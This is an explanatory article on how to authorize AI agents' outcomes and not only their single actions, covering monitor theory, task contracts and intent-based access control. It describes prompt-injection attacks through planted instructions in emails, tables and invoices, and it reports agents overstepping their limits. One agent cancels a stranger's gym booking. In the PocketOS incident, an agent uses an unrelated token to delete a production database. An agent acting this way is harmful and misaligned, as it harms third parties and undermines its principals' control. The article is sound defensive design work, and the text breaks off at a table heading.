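# Authorizing outcomes rather than actions for AI agents

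## Actions, effects, outcomes and intentions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, decides what to do next and does it by operating other software. An agent can send an email, edit a file or move money itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to use as they choose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems partly by their ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives". A person supplies a goal, and the agent works out how to achieve it.

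The agent uses other software through tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a tool call as a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters, such as "transfer" with a payee and an amount. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look up information.

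Surapani and colleagues distinguish three terms in computer security. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Access control is the model and mechanisms that express and enforce that decision. An agent can therefore prove its identity and still lack the authority for a given request.

The usual mechanism for authorizing actions is a monitor, which sits outside the requesting program, sees each request and can stop, hold or change it. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, from 1975, still guide its design. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every access to every object. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job needs. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company violates least privilege by giving a procurement agent broad access to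 financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments under the agent's name.

Administrators rarely write permissions person by person. Role-based access control attaches them to roles, such as "accounts clerk". Attribute-based access control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for US federal agencies, checks attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. Such a policy could let a clerk approve payments under a certain sum during office hours.

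Here, "principal" always means the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose approval counts. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses the word for any entity to which a system grants authorizations, which can include an agent.

### An invoice for €4,200

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of €4,200. The agent searches the mailbox for the invoice, reads the supplier's bank details in the accounting system, asks the payment service to transfer the money, and asks the accounting system to record the invoice as paid. Each of these steps is an **action**, a single operation that the agent requests.

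An **effect** is a change that an action makes in the world or in stored data, whether or not anyone requested it. Here €4,200 leaves the company's account and the invoice's status goes from "pending" to "paid". The mailbox search changes nothing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools on this basis into pure computation, reading, writing and destroying. But an action can have effects that its name doesn't indicate. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which an agent updates an invoice's status and a database trigger (a stored rule that fires automatically when a record changes) also inserts a notification. The agent had permission for the update, and the database reported success, but nobody had approved the notification. The notification is a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not call for.

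The **end state** is the condition of the system after the task has finished. For example, the company's balance is €4,200 lower and the invoice is marked as paid. The **outcome** is the end state together with all the lasting effects of the actions that produced it. If the agent can't read a scanned invoice and uploads it to a free text-recognition website, the company's own records end up the same as they would have without the upload, but the outcome is different because a copy of the supplier's bank details is now on somebody else's server.

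**Intent** is what the principal wants done and why, whether stated or inferred. The manager presumably wants to settle a genuine debt. If the invoice is forged, transferring €4,200 follows the instruction exactly but defeats its purpose.

These distinctions give three different ways to check the same payment.

An action check allows or refuses one requested action. For example, it might let an agent call the payment service for transfers of up to €5,000 each. If the bank's reply gets lost and the agent sends a permitted request again, the check allows the second transfer too, unless the monitor keeps track of the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem with an agent that may buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the principal ends up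 with two items.

An intent check tests whether the payment serves the request. A transfer of €4,200 to the wrong supplier is within the spending ceiling but fails this check. Zhou and Zhang discuss one such system, Task Shield, which tests whether an action contributes to the user's task. They treat the test as a criterion of relevance, not a source of authority. That seems right, because raising the company's overdraft limit might well help to get the invoice paid, but the manager never gave the agent permission to do it. Vendors also sell products as "intent-based access control", a label that covers several different things.

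An outcome check accepts or refuses the predicted or observed result of one or more actions. Did the agent pay this invoice once, and change nothing else? The duplicate transfer fails, and so does the stray notification. The check needs something to compare the result with, namely an approved outcome: the set of changes that the principal, or a policy the principal trusts, accepted before execution. Zhang and colleagues give this a precise form. The approved outcome *A* is a finite multiset of lasting changes, that is, a collection in which the same item can occur more than once, so that two identical payments count as two. In their example *A* has a single member:

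*A* = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid }

The observed outcome *E* lists, in the same format, the changes that the execution made. The execution counts as exact only if *E* is complete and *E* = *A*. With the trigger, *E* contains the status change plus one inserted notification, so it does not equal *A*. If the system cannot confirm that it has seen every change within the area it watches, the verdict is "indeterminate", which does not count as a pass.

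### Conditions and the moment of commit

Programmers have long used preconditions, postconditions and invariants to specify what software must achieve, and the same terms apply to agents. A **precondition** must hold before an action. For example, before an agent pays a €4,200 invoice, the invoice must still be unpaid and the account must contain at least €4,200. A **postcondition** must hold after the action. In this case, the supplier must have received €4,200 and the invoice must be marked as paid. An **invariant** must hold throughout. Here, total payments against the invoice must never exceed €4,200, and no supplier's bank details may change.

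A postcondition covers only what its author wrote down. The one above would still be true if the agent had also deleted last year's invoices. An outcome check therefore relies heavily on the clause "and change nothing else", which is much harder to verify than the payment itself because it covers everything the author did not list.

A **commit** is the moment a change becomes lasting and can no longer simply be discarded. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, defines the corresponding boundary as the last point at which the system can withhold an effect. The invoice task has at least two such points. One comes just before the accounting database commits the new status, while the system can still inspect and discard it in an open transaction. The other comes just before the bank executes the transfer. After that, the company can ask for a refund, but this is a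 second payment that depends on the supplier's cooperation.

An approval can also be withdrawn before the action it covers takes effect. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent prepares a software deployment, and then someone revokes its only approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check of their versions succeeds and the deployment goes ahead without authority. The finance manager could likewise withdraw approval for the €4,200 after the agent has read it and before the bank acts. "The manager approves this payment" is therefore a precondition that must hold at commit, even if an earlier check found that it held.

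### Why agents raise the question

Ordinary payment software causes less trouble because a programmer wrote its steps in advance, and an auditor can read them before the program runs. An agent assembles its steps as it runs, from text that Zhou and Zhang point out mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just observed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how the agent interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, and translates the plan into tool calls, which lead to a concrete operation with an amount and a recipient. The details that matter most for a payment may appear only at the end. A UT Austin lecture gives the example of a mock program that has the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and runs with full production credentials. The agent finds out whose grades to change, what values to enter and whom to notify during execution.

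The principal cannot list the agent's steps in advance. A short list will block unforeseen steps that the agent needs, and a long one will allow steps that the principal would have refused. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, either by processing them locally or by sending them to a hosted analysis service. Both plans may produce an adequate report, but the second discloses the records to an outside party. Permissions written to fit the second plan would allow that disclosure even though the task doesn't require it.

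Security specialists consider this a serious gap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Existing systems, they write, assume human users with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute, because reviewers who authorize many actions they did not initiate get tired and start approving them without careful review. One project they suggest is to let agents act tentatively and seek approval afterwards, with a rollback if it is refused.

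The underlying difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a party whose motives may differ from their own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this sort, but they still expect problems where designers specify an objective incompletely and the system exploits the gap.

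In August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that the booking system did not stop users from cancelling each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man was unlikely to have thought of forbidding this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the agent achieved the task he had requested, but in a way that he had not explicitly approved and that it could not reverse.

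### Four premises

When an agent's steps are unpredictable but its goal is not, the principal could approve the result and let the agent choose the steps. Specialists disagree about whether to do this. Surapani and colleagues hold that each tool call should be authorized individually, although they list limiting the combined effect of actions among the main unsolved problems. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper, calls the tool call the wrong boundary for approval.

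The case for authorizing outcomes rests on four premises. Premise A gives the reason for authorizing outcomes, and B and C must be true for an outcome check to be possible. If D is false, an outcome check may still be worth having, but only alongside action checks.

*(A) Checking actions one by one cannot secure the result.* Two transfers can each be under the ceiling and still pay the same invoice twice. A single action can also have a different effect from the one that was approved. Suppose the manager approves the request "pay this supplier's open invoices" when there is one, for €4,200, and another arrives before the agent executes it. The agent would then pay both. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested 1,377 valid proposals from real agents in four simulated settings and found that approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through unsafe, broadened effects in 7.8%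 of them. The premise is harder to defend against a monitor that remembers earlier actions.

*(B) Acceptable results can be stated in advance by someone entitled to do so.* This looks easy for the invoice, where the acceptable result is one transfer and one change of status. It looks harder for designing a compelling logo, which is Tomašev and colleagues' example of a task whose success depends on preference. Entitlement is a separate condition. Zhang and colleagues require the task owner or the application to supply the approved outcome, because an agent that derived it from its own request would be vouching for itself. A principal's authority also has limits. The finance manager can approve spending the company's money, but the man in the gym case had no right to give away a stranger's place, however clearly he might have asked for it.

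*(C) The result can be known, by forecast or observation, before it is final.* The accounting system can show the changed record before committing the change. The bank transfer in the example has no such preview, so anyone who wants to judge its result beforehand has to predict it. The effort needed to know the result also varies greatly between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, where validating the result takes expensive human work.

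*(D) The result covers everything the principal cares about.* Zhou and Zhang observe that completing a task does not prove that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. Defining the outcome to include all lasting effects, not just the end state, covers the invoice uploaded to an outside website, provided that someone can detect the upload. But it may not cover everything the principal cares about. Suppose the agent, while looking for the supplier's bank details, opens and reads the company's salary files but does nothing further with them. It pays the invoice once and changes no other record, but the manager may still object. This suggests a reason to govern the flow of information itself, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*.

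## How permitted actions add up to forbidden results, and what a monitor can do about it

A software release example in Zhu and Wang (2026), *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, supports premise A, that checking actions one by one cannot secure the result. An agent has to find out why a deployment failed. Its permitted actions include selecting a version of the program that nobody has reviewed yet, recording a review of that version, and routing production traffic to the selected version, which means that real customers start using it. The principal forbids only combining these actions in a way that lets customers reach an unreviewed version.

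Compare two runs of this agent:

- Safe run: select(unreviewed), record(review), route(production)
- Drifted run: select(unreviewed), route(production)

Suppose the monitor has no memory and decides using only the current request and a fixed list. When the agent asks to route production traffic, the monitor receives the same input in both runs, so it must make the same decision. Allowing the request puts unreviewed code in front of customers in the drifted run, while refusing it prevents the safe run from finishing.

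Zhu and Wang prove the general version with two actions, *a* and *b*. The policy permits *a* alone, *b* alone, or no action, but not *a* followed by *b*. A check that receives only the request *b* and the list {*a*, *b*} gets the same inputs whether or not *a* has already happened, so it must either allow the forbidden run *ab* or block the permitted run *b*.

The proof rules out only a check that has neither a history of the run nor equivalent information about the current state. An attribute-based policy could look up whether the selected version has a review on record before allowing the routing. The deployment system would then supply the memory that the monitor lacks.

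### A contract for the whole task

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a **root task contract**, a structured description of the task that the principal approves before the agent starts. It lists the sequences of effects the agent may produce, the states that must never occur, the condition that must hold when the task closes, the resources the agent may touch, and any outstanding obligations, such as the review.

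The word "root" refers to how agents plan. An agent splits its task into subgoals, hands some of them to other agents, and replaces them when something fails. The drifted run starts to go wrong at this stage, when the agent replaces its original completion condition with "production responds", which is easier to satisfy, and leaves out the review. Under the contract, an agent must submit every new or changed subgoal to a checker outside the model before acting on it. The checker rejects this replacement before any traffic moves.

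To make that decision, the checker needs to know what the agent could still do under the new subgoal. Let *t* be the sequence of effects that have already committed, *K* the set of continuations that the subgoal makes possible, *L* the set of sequences that the contract permits, and *B* the set of forbidden states. The checker accepts the subgoal only if the following holds:

for every *u* in *K*, and every initial part *v* of *u*: *tv* ∈ *L*, and no state that *v* can lead to is in *B*

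Here *tv* means *t* followed by *v*. The condition covers every initial part of a continuation because the agent may stop or crash partway through. The checker also confirms that the subgoal claims no new resources, drops no obligation without evidence, and would satisfy its parent's completion condition. Just before each effect commits, another check confirms that the effect belongs to the current plan and that neither the policy nor the relevant state has changed since the approval. If the checker can't reach a decision, it blocks the effect. The agent's own explanation of its plan doesn't affect the verdict.

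The contract therefore uses forbidden states and a closing condition to describe results, and permitted sequences to restrict how the agent may reach them.

To test the mechanism, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 workflows, each in a benign and a drifted version, which makes 96 matched cases. They replayed these under the full mechanism and five simpler checks. All six let every benign case finish. The 48 drifted cases separated them, as the results for four of the checks show:

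| Check | Stopped in time | Detected only after commit | Never caught | Entered a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Check with the full history | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Root task contract | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final-state check is the closest here to a plain outcome check, and it prevented no more than the fixed list did. It recognized 33 bad results, but only once they were permanent. The check with the full history did much better, and under it the agent entered no forbidden state. Of the 11 cases it missed, five widened the agent's resources, five relied on an out-of-date approval, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. Zhu and Wang didn't give that check any information about resources or versions, so it could hardly have caught them. The contract therefore does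 better than a check with memory because the contract receives extra information.

These results are also limited evidence. The cases follow fixed scripts rather than plans proposed by a language model, and the 48 workflows reduce to 25 distinct structures once the names of tasks and resources are removed. A score of zero forbidden states means that the software behaves as its definition requires. It doesn't measure how often real agents drift or how often a real contract would leave something out.

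The mechanism works only in finite, structured domains, where someone has listed the possible effects and states beforehand. It covers one principal and rejects attempts to combine tasks authorized by different principals. It also takes the contract as given. A model may help draft the contract from a request in ordinary language, but a trusted party has to approve the structured version. Zhu and Wang leave translating requests into contracts as a separate problem.

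Even in a finite domain, the number of possible sequences grows quickly. If two subgoals of ten actions each can be interleaved freely, there are 20!/(10!·10!) = 184,756 possible sequences. The implementation accepts at most 256 continuations for one goal and blocks anything larger, so a designer has to fix most of the ordering in advance or use a more sophisticated solver.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

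The review-and-route example needs memory, and there is a body of theory on whether it needs anything more. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps, sees only what has happened so far, and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls largely work this way.

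He found three requirements. The policy must judge each run on its own, which excludes restrictions on information flow, since no single run can show that they have been violated. Any violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. And the policy must be **prefix closed**, which means that if a run is acceptable, every initial part of it is acceptable too. Put the other way round, once a run has become unacceptable, nothing that happens later can redeem it:

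if *P*(*τ*) is false, then *P*(*τσ*) is false for every continuation *σ*

where *P* is the test that the policy applies to a run, and *τ* is the part of the run so far. Prefix closure follows from the monitor's ignorance of the future. Suppose *τ* is unacceptable but some continuation would make it acceptable. If the monitor lets *τ* through in the hope of that continuation, the program may stop right there, and then *τ* is the whole run.

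Policies that meet all three requirements are **safety properties**. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as the agent paying more than €4,200. This meaning of "safety" is much narrower than the one in "AI safety". A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, such as the supplier getting paid. Any finite run can still be extended into one that satisfies it, because a payment that hasn't been made yet can still be made later.

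A safety property can depend on what the program has already done. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read yet" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. This idea is called **history-based access control**, and it predates Schneider's paper by several years.

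The review-and-route rule fits the same pattern. A run breaks the rule when the agent routes traffic to an unreviewed version, and no later step can change that customers reached it. A halting monitor with a little memory can therefore enforce the rule. Zhu and Wang's example is a good argument against checks without memory, but not yet for authorizing outcomes.

A monitor that can only halt a run can't enforce a policy that requires something to get done. Schneider describes a seller who takes payment and then owes a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than providing the service after the customer has paid, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can do nothing. The same limit applies to the invoice, which requires one transfer and one change of status. "Nothing beyond these two changes" is a safety property, but "both changes or neither"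 is not, because a run that has made the transfer and not yet updated the status is unacceptable if it ends there and acceptable if it goes on to update the status.

Schneider also warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. This warning applies especially to an agent that can write and run its own commands.

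### Goods taken, then paid for

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. Their editing monitor can also suppress the program's actions and insert new ones. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change runs that already obey the policy.

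For example, an agent might buy photographs for a company from an online library. It has two actions, "take", which releases a photograph to the company, and "pay", which pays for it. The company's policy is that by the end of a run the agent has done both or neither. An empty run and "take, pay" are therefore acceptable, but "take" alone is not. Because the acceptable run "take, pay" starts with the unacceptable run "take", the policy isn't prefix closed.

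A halting monitor has to decide as soon as the agent requests "take", when it doesn't know whether payment will follow. The table gives the actions that actually reach the library:

| The agent requests | Halting monitor that allows "take" | Halting monitor that refuses "take" | Editing monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| take, then pay | take, pay | nothing | take, pay |
| take, then stop | take | nothing | nothing |

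If the halting monitor allows "take", the company can end up with a photograph it hasn't paid for. If it refuses, it blocks a legitimate purchase. Requiring payment first creates a different problem, since the company could then pay and receive nothing.

The editing monitor avoids this choice. When the agent requests "take", the monitor stores the request and reports success, although nothing has left the library. If the agent then requests "pay", the monitor carries out both actions. If the agent never pays, the monitor discards the stored request. Database transactions hold back changes similarly.

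This ability lets a monitor enforce many more policies. Ligatti and colleagues show that if every run eventually ends, as an agent's task normally does, an editing monitor can enforce any policy that an empty run satisfies, provided that a program can decide whether a given finite run is acceptable. For runs that may go on forever, they prove a similar result for what they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable condition, as an endless series of completed purchases does. These properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some that are neither.

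Judging outcomes differs from ordinary access control because an outcome can look wrong halfway through and right at the end. The monitor therefore has to wait until the end and keep effects from becoming final in the meantime. Otherwise, like Zhu and Wang's final-state check, it can only report damage accurately after it has happened. The monitor could instead forecast the outcome at the first step, but its verdict would then depend on the forecast's accuracy.

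Holding effects back also has limits. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because the recipient can't reply until the email is sent. Time-dependent actions are also hard to delay, because a purchase at this morning's price may not be available this afternoon. And a monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

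These limits matter more for agents than for the programs that Ligatti and colleagues had in mind, because an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next. The purchasing agent might want to check that the photograph suits the company's brochure before paying, which it can't do with only a report of success. The monitor would have to put a real copy where the agent can view it but not publish it, and the library would have to agree to this. The two held actions also need to succeed or fail together when the monitor releases them, because if the library hands over the photograph and the payment then fails, the forbidden result still occurs.

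### Events that a monitor sees but cannot stop

A monitor may also observe events it can't prevent. Schneider noted that the passage of time is one such event. A rule that nobody may wait longer than a certain number of seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), built this into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe.

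Two examples from Basin and colleagues show the difference. One policy forbids logging in for at least three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the policy by refusing logins until enough time has passed. Another policy requires the system to deliver within three units of time after a request. The monitor can't enforce this one, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, and it can't stop time from passing. In general, a halting monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation results from an action that it could have stopped. For policies that a finite-state machine can recognize, Basin and colleagues also give a procedure that decides whether this condition holds and, if it does, constructs the monitor.

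In the invoice example, the monitor can observe but not prevent several events. The finance manager may withdraw approval, another employee may pay the same invoice by hand, or the due date may pass. The first two resemble the failed login, because the monitor can respond by refusing the transfer. The due date resembles the delivery deadline, because the monitor can block a late payment but can't make the agent pay on time. Access control therefore can't guarantee an approved outcome that includes "by Friday".

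### Would memory and narrower permissions be enough?

A security engineer could accept all of this and still see no need to authorize outcomes. Most of the prohibitions a principal wants are safety properties, which a monitor can enforce if it remembers earlier actions. Tighter credentials would also make many dangerous actions impossible. Both measures are familiar, and neither requires describing the acceptable result.

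*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Muruaga built a check that keeps track of an AI agent's earlier actions. It sorts tool calls into types, such as "read" and "send externally", and has a list of pairs that may not occur in the same session. For example, an agent that has read confidential documents can't then email anyone outside the company. The check forbids longer sequences to cover attacks carried out in stages, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and sending that file to a colleague's account. The full system also limits the agent's scope and compares each action with a declared purpose.

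Muruaga tested the check on published collections of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In one test, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The check reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. On another collection, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data.

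The same experiments also show the approach's limits. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded again. Attacks that needed only one harmful action within the agent's permissions succeeded in 60.4% of cases, because there was no combination to detect. An attacker could also read data in one session and send it in another, since the memory doesn't carry over. The share of legitimate user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions.

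Rules about types of action probably can't avoid blocking some acceptable runs. The principal cares whether confidential text leaves the company, but a ban on reading confidential files and then emailing outsiders also stops an agent that reads a contract and then confirms a lunch reservation. A monitor can be stricter than the policy it enforces, as Schneider pointed out, but then it also blocks acceptable runs.

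I think the objection succeeds against premise A as it stands, because checking actions one by one fails if each check ignores the earlier actions. A check with memory fixes much of this problem, but it also brings the approach closer to authorizing outcomes. In Zhu and Wang's experiment, the check with the full history performed well because it had a catalogue of what each action does and could compute the states that a plan would reach. A monitor that tracks past actions and their effects is already working out the outcome, at least for the part of the world that its catalogue covers. The two approaches still differ over whether to write down the forbidden combinations or the acceptable result, and over how to handle runs that are acceptable only once they are complete.

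### The PocketOS deletion

A real incident is a harder test of the objection. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway.

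The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups that Crane could see were gone too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

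The main fault was that the token's permissions were too broad, which violated least privilege. If the token could only manage domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided to do. Even a check that didn't track earlier actions or evaluate outcomes would have been enough to stop it. Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind.

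Both may be partly right. The narrower Railway tokens that Abdelwahab lists each work only within one workspace, project or environment. The only option he describes as having granular permissions is a login method for outside applications. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production volume. But if the custom domains belonged to the production service, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, and limiting it to that environment might not have prevented the deletion.

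The incident doesn't support the argument from combinations, because a single request did all the damage. A list of forbidden pairs would have helped only if it had included reading an unrelated credential and then deleting something. Similarly, four of the attacks that got past Muruaga's system in his tests deleted files after a read. They got through because "read, then delete" wasn't on the list. The agent in the incident also called Railway's interface directly from a command line, so a monitor that recognized only named tools might have detected only a generic command.

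Outcomes matter here because the task concerned staging but the deletion affected production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the task and the effect did not match, whatever the cause. Any check that compared the pending change with the task would have shown that a production volume was about to be deleted.

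Railway's fix works much like an editing monitor. Its web dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, during which a user could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface, so the service accepts a deletion request but keeps the data recoverable until the delay ends. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported a few days after the deletion that Railway had also restored the lost data.

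A delay like this protects even a customer who has chosen the wrong token, which is a considerable advantage over relying on narrow credentials alone. But someone has to notice the problem in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because a missing production database is hard to overlook. If an agent had instead changed a few hundred reservations, 48 hours could easily have passed before anyone checked whether the records were correct.

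## Permission based on what the user intended

The agent at PocketOS held a token that let it delete storage volumes, but nothing in its task called for deleting one in production. **Intent-based access control** tries to close this kind of gap by making permission depend on what someone is trying to do as well as who they are, so a valid credential alone isn't enough. People have used the name for three things: detecting a person's hidden intentions, tying access to a declared purpose or task, and working out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Most writers in 2026 use it in the third sense.

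### Hidden intentions and declared purposes

*On the Possibility of Insider Threat Prevention Using Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)* (Almehmadi and El-khatib, 2017) describes a system meant to stop insiders, people with legitimate access who plan to misuse it. The system shows a person images and records the brain's involuntary electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. This is based on the Concealed Information Test, which looks for signs that someone recognizes a detail that only a person involved would know. The system combines the detected intention with an estimate of how motivated the person is, and refuses access if the resulting risk is above a threshold.

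They tested it on 30 participants. A thesis on the same system, *On the potential of intent-based access control (IBAC) in preventing insider threats*, reports that the intention detector was 100% accurate, but 30 is a small sample. If each participant counts as one verdict, a detector that misjudges one person in twenty would still get all 30 right about one time in five. The method is also of little use for AI agents, because the intention that matters is the principal's, and the principal normally states it.

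Purpose-based access control relies on such statements. In Byun and Li's version, designed for databases of personal information, each piece of data is labeled with the purposes people may use it for, such as billing but not marketing. Each query also has a purpose, and the database returns only the data whose labels allow that purpose. Thomas and Sandhu's task-based authorization, from the 1990s, instead ties permissions to the steps of a workflow. A permission takes effect when the work reaches the step that needs it and expires after use, so a clerk could approve a payment once, after a colleague has prepared it.

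Several current products for agents follow this older idea. *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough* (Banerjee, 2026) recommends giving an agent a certificate that names its task and expires within minutes. *Permission isn't purpose* (Sinha and Zaharia) describes Databricks' Omnigent, which attaches an approved purpose to a whole session. Each tool is then allowed, allowed if a person consents, or denied.

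Their demonstration uses an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. Someone has planted an instruction in the table to give an outside "auditor" access to it. Without the policy, the agent grants the access because its credentials allow it. With the policy, the system refuses the grant, pauses for a person to approve the dashboard post, and lets the rest of the job finish. This is a vendor's demonstration of a single attack, but it shows that a declared purpose can block an action that ordinary permissions would allow.

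### From a request to permission records

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) divides the field into systems where people state their intent through policies and approvals, and systems that infer it. Inference spares the user from writing a policy for every request. *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn't* describes an open-source project, also named IBAC, and explains the usual design. For the €4,200 invoice, that design would work roughly as follows.

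1. The finance manager writes "Pay Acme's invoice 4711 for €4,200". A parser, usually a separate language model, reads this message together with data that the system trusts. Here that would be the company's supplier register, where it finds Acme's bank account.
2. The parser writes permission records. The agent may search the mailbox for invoice 4711, read that invoice in the accounting system, transfer up to €4,200 to Acme's registered account, and mark invoice 4711 as paid.
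3. The application stores these records in an authorization engine. The IBAC project uses OpenFGA, an open-source engine whose documentation, OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, describes how to limit an agent to a single task.
4. Before each tool call, the engine looks for a matching record. If it finds none, it refuses the call.
5. When the task ends, the application deletes the records. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, which describes a similar design, warns that if this deletion fails, the permissions outlive the task.

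In the IBAC project, the parser takes about 5.5 seconds and each check about 9 milliseconds. The check uses no language model, and the same call and records always produce the same answer.

Suppose the emailed invoice contains a forged line giving a new bank account for Acme. The agent may believe it and ask to transfer the money there, but no record covers that account, so the engine blocks the transfer. In one of the IBAC project's tests, the agent read a planted instruction to create a calendar event. It tried ten times, was refused each time, and then answered the user's original question.

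The records themselves are only as good as the parser. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate the request as the user expressed it, the system's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that existing policy permits. Their system turns this last part into a short-lived certificate, which can include limits on amounts. For a request to record an entry of 23.50, for example, it rejects an entry of 2350. The rule for certificates is

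*P*(session) ⪯ *P*(static)

where *P*(static) is what the agent's standing permissions allow, *P*(session) is what it may do for this request, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". This holds however badly the parser does its job. But a guarantee that the agent stays within what the user asked for holds only if the certificate captures the request correctly. In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe action. It did accept some unsafe proposals as drafts for review, at rates between 9% and 27% depending on the model. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining bottleneck.

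### What the derived policies stop, and what they cost

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early example from Google. A language model writes a policy for each request, with a reason for every rule, and ordinary code then checks each command against the policy. On 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes.

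Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. The fixed policy against deletion didn't prevent this. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Only the user's request distinguished that task from the others, and it arguably made the email a legitimate instruction.

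Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also generates rules about tool names and arguments, and revises them as the agent learns more. Sapien, Google's successor to Conseca, appears in Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*. Its policies describe permitted sequences of calls and can refer to earlier results. One of their examples is the request "Pay my Acme invoice". In simplified form, the policy is

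list_invoices → result *r*; then send_money(to = Acme, amount = an amount found in *r*)

This blocks paying before reading the invoices, paying another company, and paying an invented amount. Since the sequence contains only one payment, it also blocks the duplicate transfer, which a plain permission record would allow.

The systems' results on published attack benchmarks look like this:

| System | Benchmark | Attacks that still succeeded | Effect on legitimate tasks |
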